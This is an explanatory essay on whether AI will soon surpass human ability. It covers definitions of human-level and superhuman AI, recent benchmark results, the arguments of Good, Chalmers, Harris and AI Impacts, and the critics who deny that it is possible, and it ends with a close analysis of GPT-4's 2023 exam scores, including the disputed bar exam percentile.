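# Will AI Soon Improve Beyond Human Level? The Usual Argument, the Evidence and the Doubts

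## What does it mean for AI to pass human level, and how does the usual argument run?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software for tasks that once required human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or proving a theorem. For decades each system did one job. The best-known systems today are language models, which take in text and usually images, and produce text. They can answer a question about tax law and then help fix a spreadsheet in the same conversation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable language models, openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). A 2025 article on AISafety.info, an introductory website on the subject, describes AGI as AI with a person's general reasoning ability, able to do all the same tasks and jobs except those that need a body.

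Many people in and around those companies expect AI to pass human ability within a few years. This raises three separate questions: whether AI can exceed humans at all, whether it will do so that soon, and how fast the world would change if it did. Someone can believe that AI can exceed humans, doubt that it will do so within a few years, and expect the resulting changes to take decades.

### How developers build and test a language model

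A language model starts as a large network of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it an enormous amount of text and have it repeatedly predict the next word or part of a word. After each guess, a training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation a little more probable. Some grasp of chemistry makes the next line of a chemistry textbook easier to predict, so the network learns a good deal of chemistry without anyone programming it in. In the same way, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o learned to play chess like an intermediate human player just from transcripts of games, according to AISafety.info.

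Afterwards, in reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. This works best where attempts can be scored easily and reliably. Tests can check a program and proof-checking software can check a formal proof, but no comparable check exists for an essay.

Such training has also made models better at writing out intermediate steps before they answer. A model that reasons longer produces more of these steps, which takes more time and computing power. In mathematics and programming, this usually leads to a better answer, because the model can try an approach, find the error and start again.

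Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as five hundred exam questions scored by the percentage answered correctly. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, written for Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out further requirements for benchmarks that compare machines with people. The questions should be private, so that no model has been trained on the answers. Each question should test a single ability, and an independent party should check them. A large sample of people should do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues judge that existing benchmarks fall short of these requirements, with large gaps in the testing of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking).

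### Which people, which tasks, at what cost

Human level means performance equal to people's on a stated task or set of tasks, and the phrase means little until somebody says which people. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", which handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which also covers exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty others, uses a well-educated adult as the standard.

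Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scale is stricter, since it compares AI only with skilled adults. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of those adults, an "expert" system the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. In the early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd gives the reason for using skilled people: employers don't fill most jobs with someone picked at random. AI can also be compared with a whole organisation. Todd cites the AI Futures group, which forecasts AI development and defines an "automated coder" as AI that can replace the entire software engineering staff of a company's AGI project.

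The choice of which people to compare AI with can settle a dispute before anyone looks at the evidence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that claims of beating humans often depend on quietly picking a favourable comparison group. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the opposite trick, which is to define AGI as able to do whatever any human can do. That definition requires a genius's ability in every field at once, which perhaps no person has ever had.

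Nobody is at human level in everything. The research group AI Impacts (2014) pointed out that a machine at least as good as people at each skill would, in practice, be much better than people at many of them. AI will therefore probably have been superhuman at some skills for years before it reaches human level at all of them.

One solution is to replace the single "human" level with a scale based on the whole human population. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) rate a question by the share *p* of the world's population that would answer it correctly, and give it the level −log_B(*p*). With B = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. On such scales, current AI ranks higher in knowledge than in its other abilities. The main weakness is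 the estimate of *p*, because nobody has tested the world's population and Romero and colleagues have a language model extrapolate from the groups who did take the tests.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of people. OpenAI defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work", whereas *A Definition of AGI* lists ten cognitive abilities and scores a system on each. Todd reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model that several generations have since overtaken, scored 57%. It came near human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics but fell far short in memory, speed, sight and hearing, so a test of only the first four would have given it a much higher score.

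Whether AI counts as human-level also depends on its cost. AI Impacts observes that AI that does a person's work for ten billion dollars a year is human-level in one sense but useless as a replacement for that person. This looser sense is enough to show what machines can do, but the stricter one, human level at human cost, matters for jobs and economic growth. Surveys of AI researchers have used the stricter sense, asking when unaided machines will do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The human standard also varies with the tools and time people have. A mathematician with algebra software, for example, is much harder to match than the same mathematician with a pencil.

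*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from this that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. That seems right about the phrase on its own, but the objection doesn't apply to a specific claim such as "better than the median lawyer at finding errors in contracts, for less money", which anyone can test.

Superhuman means better than the best human experts at a stated task or set of tasks. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at long division. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures defines "far better" as a gap between the machine and the best humans that is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

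### Ahead of the experts, behind an ordinary adult

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades theorists looked for a method that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network without making random choices. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published such a method. They verified and then simplified the result, but credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model. Aaronson (2026), a prominent theorist, calls the problem a huge open one in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* and says his wife had spent roughly two years on it. Days later, in *Every call*, he wrote of "newly superhuman AI mathematicians".

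The month's most famous result is a less clear example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which software can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct. According to press coverage summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the proof came out of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Anthropic's model Claude, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The proof therefore shows that an expert working with AI can beat all experts working without it, which is a different achievement from AI doing so alone.

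*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 544 easy items, such as counting how many of the front coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the spanning-tree method, scored highest under this stricter rule, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). People also make mistakes on easy questions, so this score alone doesn't show that the model is below an ordinary adult. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

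Tests of vision alone show a clearer deficit. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions about images and kept only those that three people, working independently, all answered correctly. The best of the eight models tested, GPT-6 Astra (the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra), solved 65.6%, where a question counted as solved if any of three tries was correct. No model scored above 27.5% on counting. Su and colleagues also removed questions that models had already mastered, which lowers the models' scores, so the figures don't measure how often a model misreads an everyday picture. They do show that the best model tested does worse than ordinary people on a large set of simple visual tasks.

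Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, tested people and models on the same 85 items, such as following one rope through a tangle and reading off the labels along it. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and letting models reason longer barely helped. They built the puzzles so that no single description in words could contain all the information needed to answer, so a model that reasons from such a description is missing some of it. The paper was published in July 2026, before the autumn's models came out.

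Examples like these go out of date quickly. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 text-based trick questions and everyday puzzles, was for a time a standard example of ordinary people beating AI models. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it. Its makers have since struck out the sentence on their website saying that people outperformed every model tested.

### The argument in five steps

The argument for expecting AI to surpass humans soon has a fairly standard form. Two short AISafety.info articles give most of it, and the numbered steps below set it out.

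1. Machines can exceed human intelligence. The usual ground is that the brain is a physical system, and nothing known reserves its abilities for living tissue.
2. AI has risen fast on tests made for people. In a few years, on AISafety.info's telling, models went from a high-school level to a PhD level at answering questions in science, mathematics and programming.
3. The causes of the rise will persist. As of April 2025, AISafety.info put the yearly growth in spending on AI training at 2.6 times, in computation per dollar at 1.35 times and in the efficiency of algorithms at 3 times. Multiplied together, these come to roughly a tenfold gain each year in effective computing power.
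4. Nothing stops the rise at human level.
5. AI will speed up its own development by doing a growing share of the research that produces better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

The argument's conclusion is that AI will pass human level soon. Here "soon", or "near term", means between now and about 2030. AISafety.info is more cautious than many who use the argument, and gives the timeframe as "in decades or even just a few years".

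If steps 1 and 4 are true, AI could pass human level some day, but that could be in 2030 or 2300. The date depends mainly on steps 2, 3 and 5. Step 4 also affects it, because progress that slowed near human level without stopping would still delay the date. The conclusion depends least on step 5. If the causes in step 3 are strong enough, AI will pass human level without helping to improve itself, and self-improvement mainly adds the possibility of a quick move from there to superintelligence.

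Another weakness of the argument is that it uses "human level" in two senses. In step 2 it means the level of the people who sit a given exam, on that exam. In the conclusion it usually means the level of the best experts at nearly all mental work. The argument therefore needs an extra premise, that exam scores track the wider ability, and much of the disagreement is about that premise. A reader commenting on an AISafety.info article rejected the premise by comparing exams to chess. Computers have played chess at grandmaster level since the 1990s, which in a person would indicate high intelligence, yet nobody had built a generally intelligent machine by then. The reader thought success at written exams was no better as evidence.

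Other sceptics accept more of the argument. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes "responsible" sceptics, with whom Williams broadly sides. They grant that AI has improved rapidly, and they grant step 1, at least in that they don't think human abilities have some mysterious basis no machine could replicate. They dispute the speed in steps 3 and 5 and, in part, the reach of step 4, since they expect self-improvement to be slower and any superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful than its proponents say. They also doubt that superintelligence would transform the world very shortly after it arrived, a claim often made alongside the argument but not supported by any of its five steps. Williams knows of no decisive argument for the sceptics' side, and he thinks even their best arguments leave the direction of change undisputed.

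## Why think machines can exceed human intelligence, and what does that say about timing?

Even the sceptics Williams describes accept step 1 of the usual argument, that machines can exceed human intelligence. The reasons for accepting it long predate language models. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that those machines could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

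This reasoning assumes a machine that has already passed human ability. Sam Harris, David Chalmers and AI Impacts have each argued that people will build such a machine. They rely on different assumptions, and none of the three shows that it will happen by 2030.

### Three versions of the argument

In his 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris argues that anyone who doubts superintelligent AI is coming must find a fault in one of three assumptions. The first is that intelligence is information processing in physical systems. Brains are made of atoms and can think flexibly about many subjects, so matter can do it. The second is that people will keep improving their machines, because intelligence is so valuable that only a catastrophe worse than any in history could make them stop for good. The third is that people aren't at or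 near the peak of intelligence. Harris adds that machines could surpass us through speed alone. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no smarter than a team of university researchers would do 20,000 years of their work in a week.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a more careful version. By human-level AI Chalmers means AI at least as intelligent as an average person. Superintelligence is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

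1. Equivalence: there will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Extension: if there is human-level AI, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than any human, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification: if there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon afterwards be superintelligence, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to ban the research would be a defeater. The definition is deliberately narrow, because if everything that could prevent superintelligence counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be true by definition and uninteresting. Harris predicts that people will keep developing AI, whereas Chalmers only says what follows if they do.

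Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly with an argument from brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey physical laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. Such a system would be human-level AI.

Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom weakened this argument by pointing out that intelligence may have evolved on only a tiny fraction of planets, and that any intelligent beings would find themselves on one of those planets, however unlikely intelligence was to evolve. Chalmers later accepted in *The Singularity: A Reply* that this raises enough doubt to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

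Brain emulation isn't enough to support the extension premise, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Ordinary human reproduction doesn't yield steadily cleverer children either. Chalmers therefore requires an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He gives machine learning as an example, since developers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. Language models come from such a method, which makes the extension premise easier to believe now than in 2010.

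The amplification premise comes from Good, and it rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed how much depends on this assumption by applying Good's reasoning to teaching. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers, who could do the same, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects that to happen. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and pupils' brains have limits. Anyone who uses Good's argument has to explain why designing AI is different.

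AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) avoids this problem because its argument does not depend on machines designing machines. It argues that superhuman AI is feasible and that people will have strong incentives to build it, so they probably will. It defines superhuman AI as a set of systems that together perform at human level on virtually all tasks and substantially better on some.

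Nobody can do every job, but the human population as a whole proves that a system can, because for any task that people can do there is somebody who does it, at the cost of one person's labour. AI Impacts then finds no reason to think that people are near the limit of ability. Many tasks leave room for improvement. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and nobody could choose lunch from a menu much better than they do, but a machine could do even these simple tasks faster or more cheaply.

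Machines also have physical advantages. AI Impacts quotes Joseph Carlsmith's summary of figures from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*:

| | Brain | Machine | Rough ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second | a processor's clock ticks about 2 billion times a second | 10 million |
| Signal speed | hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second, with optical links | 1 million |
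| Size | whatever fits in a skull | up to a warehouse | |

These figures compare the speed of individual parts, so they are weak evidence of how fast a whole machine would think. A brain runs billions of neurons at once, and a program may need many clock cycles to imitate what one neuron does in a moment. The figures show that faster minds are physically possible, but they don't justify Harris's step from circuits that are a million times faster to a machine that thinks a million times faster.

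AI that did most human work better or more cheaply would be worth at least as much as the world's labour market. Its makers would probably keep a substantial part of that value, as software companies do now, which would give them an incentive to build it. AI Impacts calls this step in the argument relatively uncertain, because legal or social penalties could cancel the profit.

### Could a machine lack something that brains have?

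Some philosophers deny that any machine could do what a brain does. J. R. Lucas argued this in 1961 from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel proved that if a machine applies a consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough for basic arithmetic, some true statement of arithmetic cannot be proved from them. Lucas thought a human mathematician could still see that the statement is true, and concluded that the mathematician is more than a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument and suggested that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

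Most scholars reject the argument. To see that Gödel's statement is true, the mathematician has to know that the axioms are consistent, and nobody could be sure of that for a system complicated enough to represent a human mind. Chalmers adds that even if Penrose is right about the brain, it is still a physical mechanism, so engineers could in principle build a machine that uses the same quantum processes. The machine might not be an ordinary computer, but it would be artificial and intelligent.

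Chalmers answers Hubert Dreyfus in the same way. Dreyfus argued in 1972 that human thought, unlike the AI programs of the time, doesn't work by manipulating symbols according to rules. But he allowed that the brain might be another kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units. Today's language models are networks of that general kind, so this form of the objection doesn't apply to them.

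John Searle's objection is different, because it allows that a machine could behave exactly like a person. In his 1980 thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written instructions for matching Chinese characters with others. The replies make perfect sense to Chinese speakers, but the person understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Chalmers sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, so the argument doesn't show whether machines would be conscious or understand anything. That matters a great deal for some questions, but a machine that found cures for diseases would change medicine whether or not it understood them.

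Selmer Bringsjord raised a more technical objection, arguing that ordinary computers can never create a machine of a higher computational class and so can never reach superintelligence. Chalmers replies that superintelligence doesn't require a higher class. If people are in the class of ordinary computers, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was near the highest intelligence possible within it.

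That leaves the possibility that something non-physical helps control what people do, and that nobody can copy it. Chalmers, who has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is non-physical, sees little evidence for this stronger claim, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

### Is there such a thing as "smarter than humans"?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that the phrase "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Intelligence, in his view, is a collection of many abilities that can't be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly also expects the same trade-offs as in any engineering, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. He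 therefore predicts many kinds of artificial mind that are better than us at some things, but none that is better at everything.

Kelly is right that AI's abilities are uneven, as the tests of vision show. But the trade-off has been weaker than he expected, since a single language model now writes programs, proves theorems and translates letters.

The argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. AI Impacts' definition covers a set of systems, so the conclusion would hold even if a different specialised system did each job. Chalmers rewrites the argument without the word "intelligence". Suppose we can build systems that have more of some ability G, such as programming, than we do, and that having more G brings a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with still more. Then G will rise far beyond the human level unless something prevents it. Any other ability H will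 rise too, provided that a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H.

This answers Kelly, but it also weakens the conclusion. The argument leaves open the factual question of whether being better at programming brings better scientific judgement, or any wisdom at all. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities are correlated to make the result important, but he calls the extent of the correlation an open question.

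Kelly also objects to the cost of brain emulation. In theory any computer can carry out any computation, but only with unlimited memory and time. Kelly thinks a machine could think like a person in real time only if it were made of something very like brain tissue, and that having a baby would then be cheaper. This may well be a problem for emulation, but not for machines that reach the same results in other ways, and Kelly himself expects those to exceed us in many respects.

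### Possible, but too hard to build?

Something can be physically possible and still be beyond anyone's power to make. AI Impacts gives the example of the exact arrangement of water in Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes. That arrangement is possible, because it has just happened, but nobody may ever be able to make it happen again. Another example is a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code. Computing the code takes a moment, but finding data that produces a given code can be practically impossible, even when such data certainly exists.

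AI Impacts thinks that building superhuman AI is different from both examples. The likely reason is that each example requires matching one exact target, whereas many different machines would count as superhuman AI. Existing AI also does many of the things human minds do, so it would be surprising if doing them better required something impossible. These points suggest that superhuman AI is probably feasible, but they don't prove it, and two groups of researchers have argued the opposite.

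In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They believe that the mind is entirely physical, but say that nobody can ever obtain a good enough model of it. To simulate a brain from the laws of physics, someone would have to specify the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings that constantly affect them.

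Landgrebe and Smith also think that learning from data can't get round this, because human behaviour is non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, a long enough record of one case shows what happens on average across all cases. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a bet that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of all players rises by 5% a round, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But over many rounds almost every player loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. They argue that human life is far less regular than this bet, and that the situations in which an AI system is used will always differ from those in its training data, so good results in training don't guarantee good results in use.

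But the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that the system will fail. Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains respond well to new situations without preparation, and brains also have only a limited past to learn from. So at least one kind of physical system can do this, and evolution produced it without a model of it. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) similarly argues that their earlier book shows at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith also predict that models won't cope with text unlike anything in their training material. But GPT-6.2 Astra can't have copied the main ideas of the new spanning-tree method from its training data, because nobody had found such a method before.

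In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim a formal proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. A problem is intractable if the computing time it needs grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could finish. They imagine an engineer who has samples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation *s* with what somebody did in it. The engineer must find a program *A*, no longer than a set length, that satisfies

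Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε.

Here *B* is the set of all behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours suitable in situation *s*. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε is a small margin. The program therefore only has to do slightly better than chance, which makes the claimed result look very strong.

The proof works by reduction, showing that anyone who could solve this problem could also solve another that is already known to be hard. In that other problem, either some short program predicts a source of data perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to tell which.

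Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in van Rooij and colleagues' proof. The proof's reduction needs a learning method that works on almost any source of data, including sources built to be unlearnable. Human behaviour is a much narrower source, since chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore proved that some data is too hard to learn from, which computer scientists already knew, but didn't show that human behaviour is an example. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable, when it is easy.

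This doesn't prove that human-level AI is tractable, as Guerzhoy (2026) acknowledges. But *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* explains why intractability would be surprising. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, then either P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture in computer science, is false, or humans are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. Such an accident remains conceivable because, as Shulman and Bostrom pointed out, observers would exist only on planets where it had happened.

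### "When, not if"

People who find these arguments convincing often say that superhuman AI will certainly arrive and only the date is unknown. Harris also argues that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because "any progress is enough", and he calls it a "total non sequitur" to reply that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away. He has a reasonable point about safety, since nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build such a machine safely, and a distant date is therefore no reason to relax. But he is wrong that any rate of progress is enough, as a simple sum shows.

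Suppose that human level is 3 units above where AI is now. In the first year AI gains 1 unit, in the second ½, in the third ¼, and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. After *n* years the total is

1 + ½ + ¼ + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

After ten years it is about 1.998. AI improves every year forever but never passes 2, so it never gets to 3. Harris describes the future as a choice between two doors. Behind one, progress stops, and behind the other, it continues until machines are smarter than we are. In this example, progress continues but machines never become smarter than we are.

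Gains can also shrink without the total having a ceiling. If the yearly gains are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total eventually passes any number. It passes 3 in year 11, but doesn't pass 10 until year 12,367. In that case, "when, not if" would be true but of little use to anyone who wanted to know what to expect in their lifetime.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, similarly objected to Chalmers that if each improvement is exponentially smaller than the last, the series approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument rules this out by definition, since each new machine must exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount, δ, and enough such increases add up to any given amount. The mathematics is right, but it doesn't show whether real improvements will stay that large, which depends on the proportionality thesis.

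Chalmers notes that the thesis could fail if the gains shrink with each generation. A 10% increase in intelligence might lead to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of only about 21% even if that went on for ever. He thinks the opposite is more likely, because small differences between designers can make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. The example is suggestive, but a comparison between people is weak evidence about how much each generation of machines would improve on the last.

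The example is not evidence that AI's gains are halving every year. If the ceiling in the example were above human level, AI would still pass human level despite its shrinking gains. The result also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers notes that an argument that works on one scale can fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so it matters that the scale corresponds to something people care about.

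Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he did not claim to have shown that superintelligence was near, although he personally thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100. When Igor Aleksander objected that existing AI was very far from human level, Chalmers replied that this might cast doubt on predictions of years, and perhaps of decades, but hardly on centuries. When Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate, Chalmers gave a rough timetable: until the end of this century to simulate individual cells well, a second century for the rest of the brain's structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. AI Impacts is less specific, concluding only that superhuman AI will very likely exist "at some point".

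The case for possibility is therefore strong, and the published attempts to prove AI can't exceed human intelligence have failed. Feasibility is also very likely, though nobody has proved it. But neither tells us when it would happen. In the example above, AI would cover the 3 units in three years if it gained 1 unit every year, but in three hundred years if it gained a hundredth of a unit every year. Harris's assumptions hold in both cases, so only evidence about AI's performance, and about what has been improving it, can help to tell them apart.

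## What have AI systems scored on exams written for people?

Exams make it easy to compare AI with people, because thousands of people have taken the same tests under known conditions. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 along with its scores on more than thirty exams and contests. Many later models have outperformed GPT-4, but its results are a good place to start because they include its best-known success and some failures that got much less attention.

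### GPT-4's results in 2023

For its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used recent official exam papers where these were public, and otherwise bought practice papers. The multiple-choice prompts included worked examples from a similar exam, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation before choosing an answer. It wrote each essay only once, and one or two contractors experienced in marking such essays graded it. OpenAI converted the marks to each exam's scale and estimated a percentile, meaning the percentage of human candidates who scored lower. It had not trained GPT-4 specifically for the exams, but some questions had appeared in the training data, so it also calculated each score without them and published the lower of the two.

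The table compares some of the results with those of GPT-3.5, the previous model. Percentiles are in brackets. AP exams, which American pupils take after university-level courses at school, are graded from 1 to 5.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (licence to practise law) | 213 of 400 (10th) | 298 of 400 (90th) |
| LSAT (law school entrance) | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
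| SAT Math (university entrance) | 590 of 800 (70th) | 700 of 800 (89th) |
| GRE Verbal (graduate school entrance) | 154 of 170 (63rd) | 169 of 170 (99th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 of 6 (54th) |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) |
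| Codeforces (programming contests) | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

GPT-4 improved greatly in law and biology but not at all in English essays. In mathematics, it rose from the lowest AP Calculus grade to the second highest, but its AMC 10 score fell to 30. Random guessing would earn the same score on average, since the test has 25 questions worth six points each, with five options per question. In programming, it solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode.

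OpenAI described GPT-4's results as "human-level performance on the majority of these professional and academic exams". That is fair if "human level" means the level of the people who take each exam. GPT-4 scored above nearly every candidate in the biology olympiad but below more than 95% of the competitors on Codeforces, so a single percentile can't summarize its performance.

Percentiles can also make an improvement look dramatic when human scores are close together. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) compares the two models on a 2021 exam for trainee plastic surgeons. GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly, which put it in the 3rd percentile of 1,255 trainees, while GPT-4 answered 78% correctly and reached the 97th.

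### How good was the bar exam result?

The bar exam result got the most publicity. Half of the marks on the Uniform Bar Exam come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two longer written tasks. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), published three months before GPT-4's release, reported that GPT-3.5 took 107 sample papers without reaching a passing standard on the multiple-choice half. GPT-4 scored 158 out of 200 on that half and 140 out of 200 on the writing, for a total of 298. The most common pass mark is 270, and even Arizona's high threshold was 273, as the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* noted.

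OpenAI's outside collaborators tested GPT-4 on the bar exam. Three of them, Katz, Bommarito and Gao, reported a total score of about 297 in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*. The paper focuses on whether GPT-4 passed and mentions the 90th percentile only in a footnote, which compares the score with a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration". OpenAI, however, publicised a score in "the top 10% of test takers" without saying which test takers it meant.

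Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, tried to find out. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, so most estimates use charts that Illinois published for its own, similar exam. The state's February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score much lower than July's candidates. The middle candidate in Illinois scored about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with several groups:

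| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Each row compares the same GPT-4 score with a different group of people. The first two rows come from the Illinois charts, but no such chart exists for first-time candidates, so Martínez assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Their average is 287.6, and the published estimates imply a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 0.3 standard deviations above that average, which in a normal distribution puts it ahead of about 62% of first-time candidates.

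About 31 of those 100 first-timers score below 270 and fail. GPT-4 beats all 31, plus another 31 of the 69 who pass. Since 31 is 45% of 69, GPT-4 is at the 45th percentile of those who passed. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th, but its results and tables give the 45th, which matches this calculation.) The essay percentile falls much further because GPT-4 scored 140, only slightly above 135, which is half of the pass mark. Once Martínez removed everyone below 135, few people were left for GPT-4 to beat.

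Martínez also questioned the essay score. Official graders have special training and a detailed rubric, and they first practise on 30 essays so that they mark alike. Katz and colleagues, some of them lawyers, instead compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, but nobody knows what marks those answers received. At first, they also knew which essays were GPT-4's. If the true essay score were 9 points lower, GPT-4's essays would be at the 24th percentile of first-time test-takers.

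Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that such marking always varies, but argued that an error large enough to change the conclusion was unlikely, given the sample answers and several reviewers. Independent lawyers who graded a sample without knowing who had written it gave the same marks or higher. This is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4 passed, and Martínez agrees that only a wildly wrong essay score could overturn it, since GPT-4 was 28 points above the usual pass mark. But the "top 10%" claim holds only against the weaker February group.

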